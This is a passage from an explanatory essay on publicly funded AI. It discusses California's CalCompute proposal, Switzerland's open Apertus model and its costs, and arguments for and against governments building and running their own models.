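This weakens the case for CalCompute a little, because it shows that public institutions can pool computers without a special statute. The Fresno team might get its 64 chips this way, though it would be using 6 percent of the whole network for three months. A start-up or a charity with no campus partner would probably find it harder to get chips. The network is also small for training models. If all its chips were as fast as those the Swiss used and nobody else needed them, training the larger version of Apertus would take almost a year.

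### Switzerland's open model

Apertus (Latin for "open") came out on September 2, 2025. Switzerland's two federal technology universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Most of the money was public. The board that oversees the federal universities committed 20 million francs for 2025 to 2028 to the national AI institute behind the work, and the model was trained on Alps, a public supercomputer that cost about 100 million francs.

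Apertus has two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, in more than 1,000 languages. About 40 percent of the text was not in English, including some in Swiss German and Romansh. The developers used only publicly available text and left out websites whose owners had asked AI crawlers to stay away, even if the text had been collected before the request.

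The Swiss team behind Apertus published the model's weights (its finished parameters), along with its training code, data preparation methods and saved copies from different stages of training. Many companies release only the weights. Anyone can use Apertus commercially, adapt it or run it on their own machines. A newspaper could check whether its articles were in the training data, which it usually cannot do with a commercial model.

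Swisscom, a telecommunications company majority-owned by the Swiss state, offers Apertus to business customers. The main host for most other people is the Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit that runs public models on donated computers in several countries.

Apertus was never close to the leading models. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations per parameter per token:

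6 × (70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>

SB 53's training-compute threshold for a frontier model is about 16 times the amount used to train Apertus, so the law's safety rules would not cover it. In size and amount of training text, Apertus resembles Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had released more than a year earlier. Its developers reported that it matched or beat comparable open models on multilingual tests, an achievement for a public team. But it handled only text, while by 2026 the best commercial models were writing and testing software as agents. People who want the most capable assistant have no reason to choose Apertus, but it makes more sense for those who need to know what went into a model, keep data on their own computers or work in a neglected language.

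### The case for public provision

Mazzucato and Gernone argue in Project Syndicate that innovation has a direction and that a technology's design does more than regulation to determine who benefits from it. Their best example is the internet, whose publicly funded designers made a neutral network that carries anyone's data. They contrast it with the telephone, which the American government mostly left to private monopolies that it regulated. In 1955 AT&T persuaded the regulator to ban another company's device for reducing noise on telephone receivers. A court overturned the ban a year later, so the law could correct the monopoly, but only after the inventor sued.

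Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply similar reasoning to open models. They accept that regulation is essential and can curb harmful behaviour, but say it does little to guarantee access. This is true of SB 53, since a developer can follow every safety rule in it and still raise its prices, withdraw a model or refuse to let researchers examine one.

They also argue that free models from companies are an unreliable substitute. They cite a report that Llama 4 will be the last of Meta's open Llama family, and note that Alibaba ended free access to its Qwen Code tool in April 2026. Outside researchers who test a commercial model through the company's service often cannot verify which version they are testing, and the company can end their access.

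Most people cannot run a large model even when its weights are published. Tan and colleagues compare this to a free library so large that visitors have to hire a guide to find a book. They want public money to also fund the computers that run the model, the data, and the work that turns a raw model into a usable product. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States already does some of this for researchers by letting them look inside open models and experiment on them without owning the hardware.

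Tan works for the Public AI Network, which promotes this idea, so the paper is advocacy by people with relevant experience. Its case is most persuasive for researchers, who need a kind of access that companies have little reason to sell. It is less persuasive for ordinary users, who in 2026 can choose between several capable free chatbots, though Tan and colleagues reply that these users may be giving up their data in exchange.

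### Ninety-two thousand subscriptions

Apertus's developers estimated that training the larger version would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips once everything was working. Renting chips for those 8.8 million chip-hours would have cost roughly $18 million to $27 million. For the midpoint of about $22 million, the Swiss government could instead have bought 92,000 people, about 1 percent of the population, a year's subscription to a commercial chatbot at $20 a month.

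The comparison makes Apertus look cheaper than it is, because it leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the cost of running the model afterwards. The subscriptions would also have given people a better assistant. But they would have run out after a year, leaving Switzerland with no model to inspect or adapt and no team that had learned to build one. Apertus is good value as a public chatbot only if many people use it, but it may be cheap as a research instrument, since one published model can serve thousands of scientists.

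A public model also costs more to run as more people use it, because every answer takes chip time and electricity. A GPS signal, by contrast, costs the same to send whether a thousand phones receive it or a billion. If a million people each asked a public chatbot ten questions a day, and each answer cost half a cent, the bill would be about $18 million a year, close to the cost of training. A popular public model would need a permanent budget, and a government might respond to heavy use by rationing it.

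### Ageing models and missing users

Tan and colleagues cite GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope in response to the claim that governments are bad at technology. Hubble launched in 1990 with a misshapen mirror, which astronauts corrected for three years later, and it has been very successful since. It was still useful after the delay because the stars were still there to observe, but a language model that arrived three years late would be mostly obsolete.

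Sweden's public model GPT-SW3 was meant to make up for ChatGPT's poor Swedish, but commercial models have since become fluent, so the original reason for building it has mostly gone. The same could happen with some of the languages in Apertus, though companies have less to gain from supporting Romansh, which has around 60,000 speakers.

Small countries also divide their resources. Tan and colleagues say that separate European projects for French, Finnish, Norwegian and other languages left no single team with enough computing power for a leading model. Europe has responded with OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 institutions with more than 10 million chip-hours. That computing time is only slightly more than the Swiss estimate for one version of Apertus. Tan and colleagues call the project's models so far "unremarkable" next to the best open ones.

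Downloads give some idea of demand, which is hard to measure. Tan and colleagues collected these monthly figures in January 2026 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

| Model | Maker | Downloads a month |
|---|---|---|
| CLAP, which links sounds to text | LAION, a nonprofit using public supercomputers | 14 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 6 million |
| Pythia | EleutherAI, a nonprofit | 900,000 |
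| OLMo 3 7B | Ai2, a nonprofit | 170,000 |

Download counts don't measure how many people use a model, since one program can fetch the same model thousands of times. Even so, the nonprofit language models have far fewer downloads than Meta's, while CLAP, a nonprofit model that links sounds to text, has many more. One plausible reason is that developers build CLAP into other products, so it doesn't have to compete with a polished chatbot for the public's attention.

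This suggests spending public money on things that age slowly or that companies neglect. Open data sets last longer than the models trained on them, and LAION's led to image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Tests also stay useful when new models come out, such as one that a public project in Singapore helped build to check how well any model handles Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. A government could also adapt the best current open model for use in its hospitals, at a small fraction of the cost of training its own. That would work only as long as companies kept releasing good open models, which is a reason to keep a team that could train one if they stopped.

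### Whom a public model serves

A public model could also serve the government's interests more than the public's. Ministers may want a national model for prestige or security and care little whether anyone uses it. A ministry that runs a chatbot could read people's questions about their taxes, health or immigration status, and train the chatbot to defend the ministry's policies.

Because Apertus is open, anyone who distrusts the Swiss state can copy it and run it elsewhere, and researchers can look for political bias in its data and answers. A closed government chatbot would lack these partial safeguards. Public computing raises a different problem, because whoever allocates the machines can favour friendly projects. The governor's Secretary of Government Operations would appoint 8 of the CalCompute consortium's 14 members, and legislative leaders would choose the other 6 from labour unions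 and public interest groups.

Private companies may also collect much of the benefit. Tan and colleagues note that Meta and similar companies would gain if governments paid to run open models, because cheaper computing makes the products built on it more valuable. If CalCompute gave chips to any start-up that asked, it would promote AI in general, as South Korea's grants do, and California would have no particular reason to expect the start-ups to build a smoke forecast rather than another advertising tool.

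Mazzucato and Gernone's remedy is to attach conditions to public money, including clear goals, openness and a share of the profits. For a computing cluster, the first two would be fairly easy to apply. The operator could publish every project's name, purpose and chip-hours, and reserve part of the machine for needs the legislature has named. The Fresno team would get its 138,000 chip-hours if it agreed to release its model and report, after the next fire season, how many towns had received an earlier warning.
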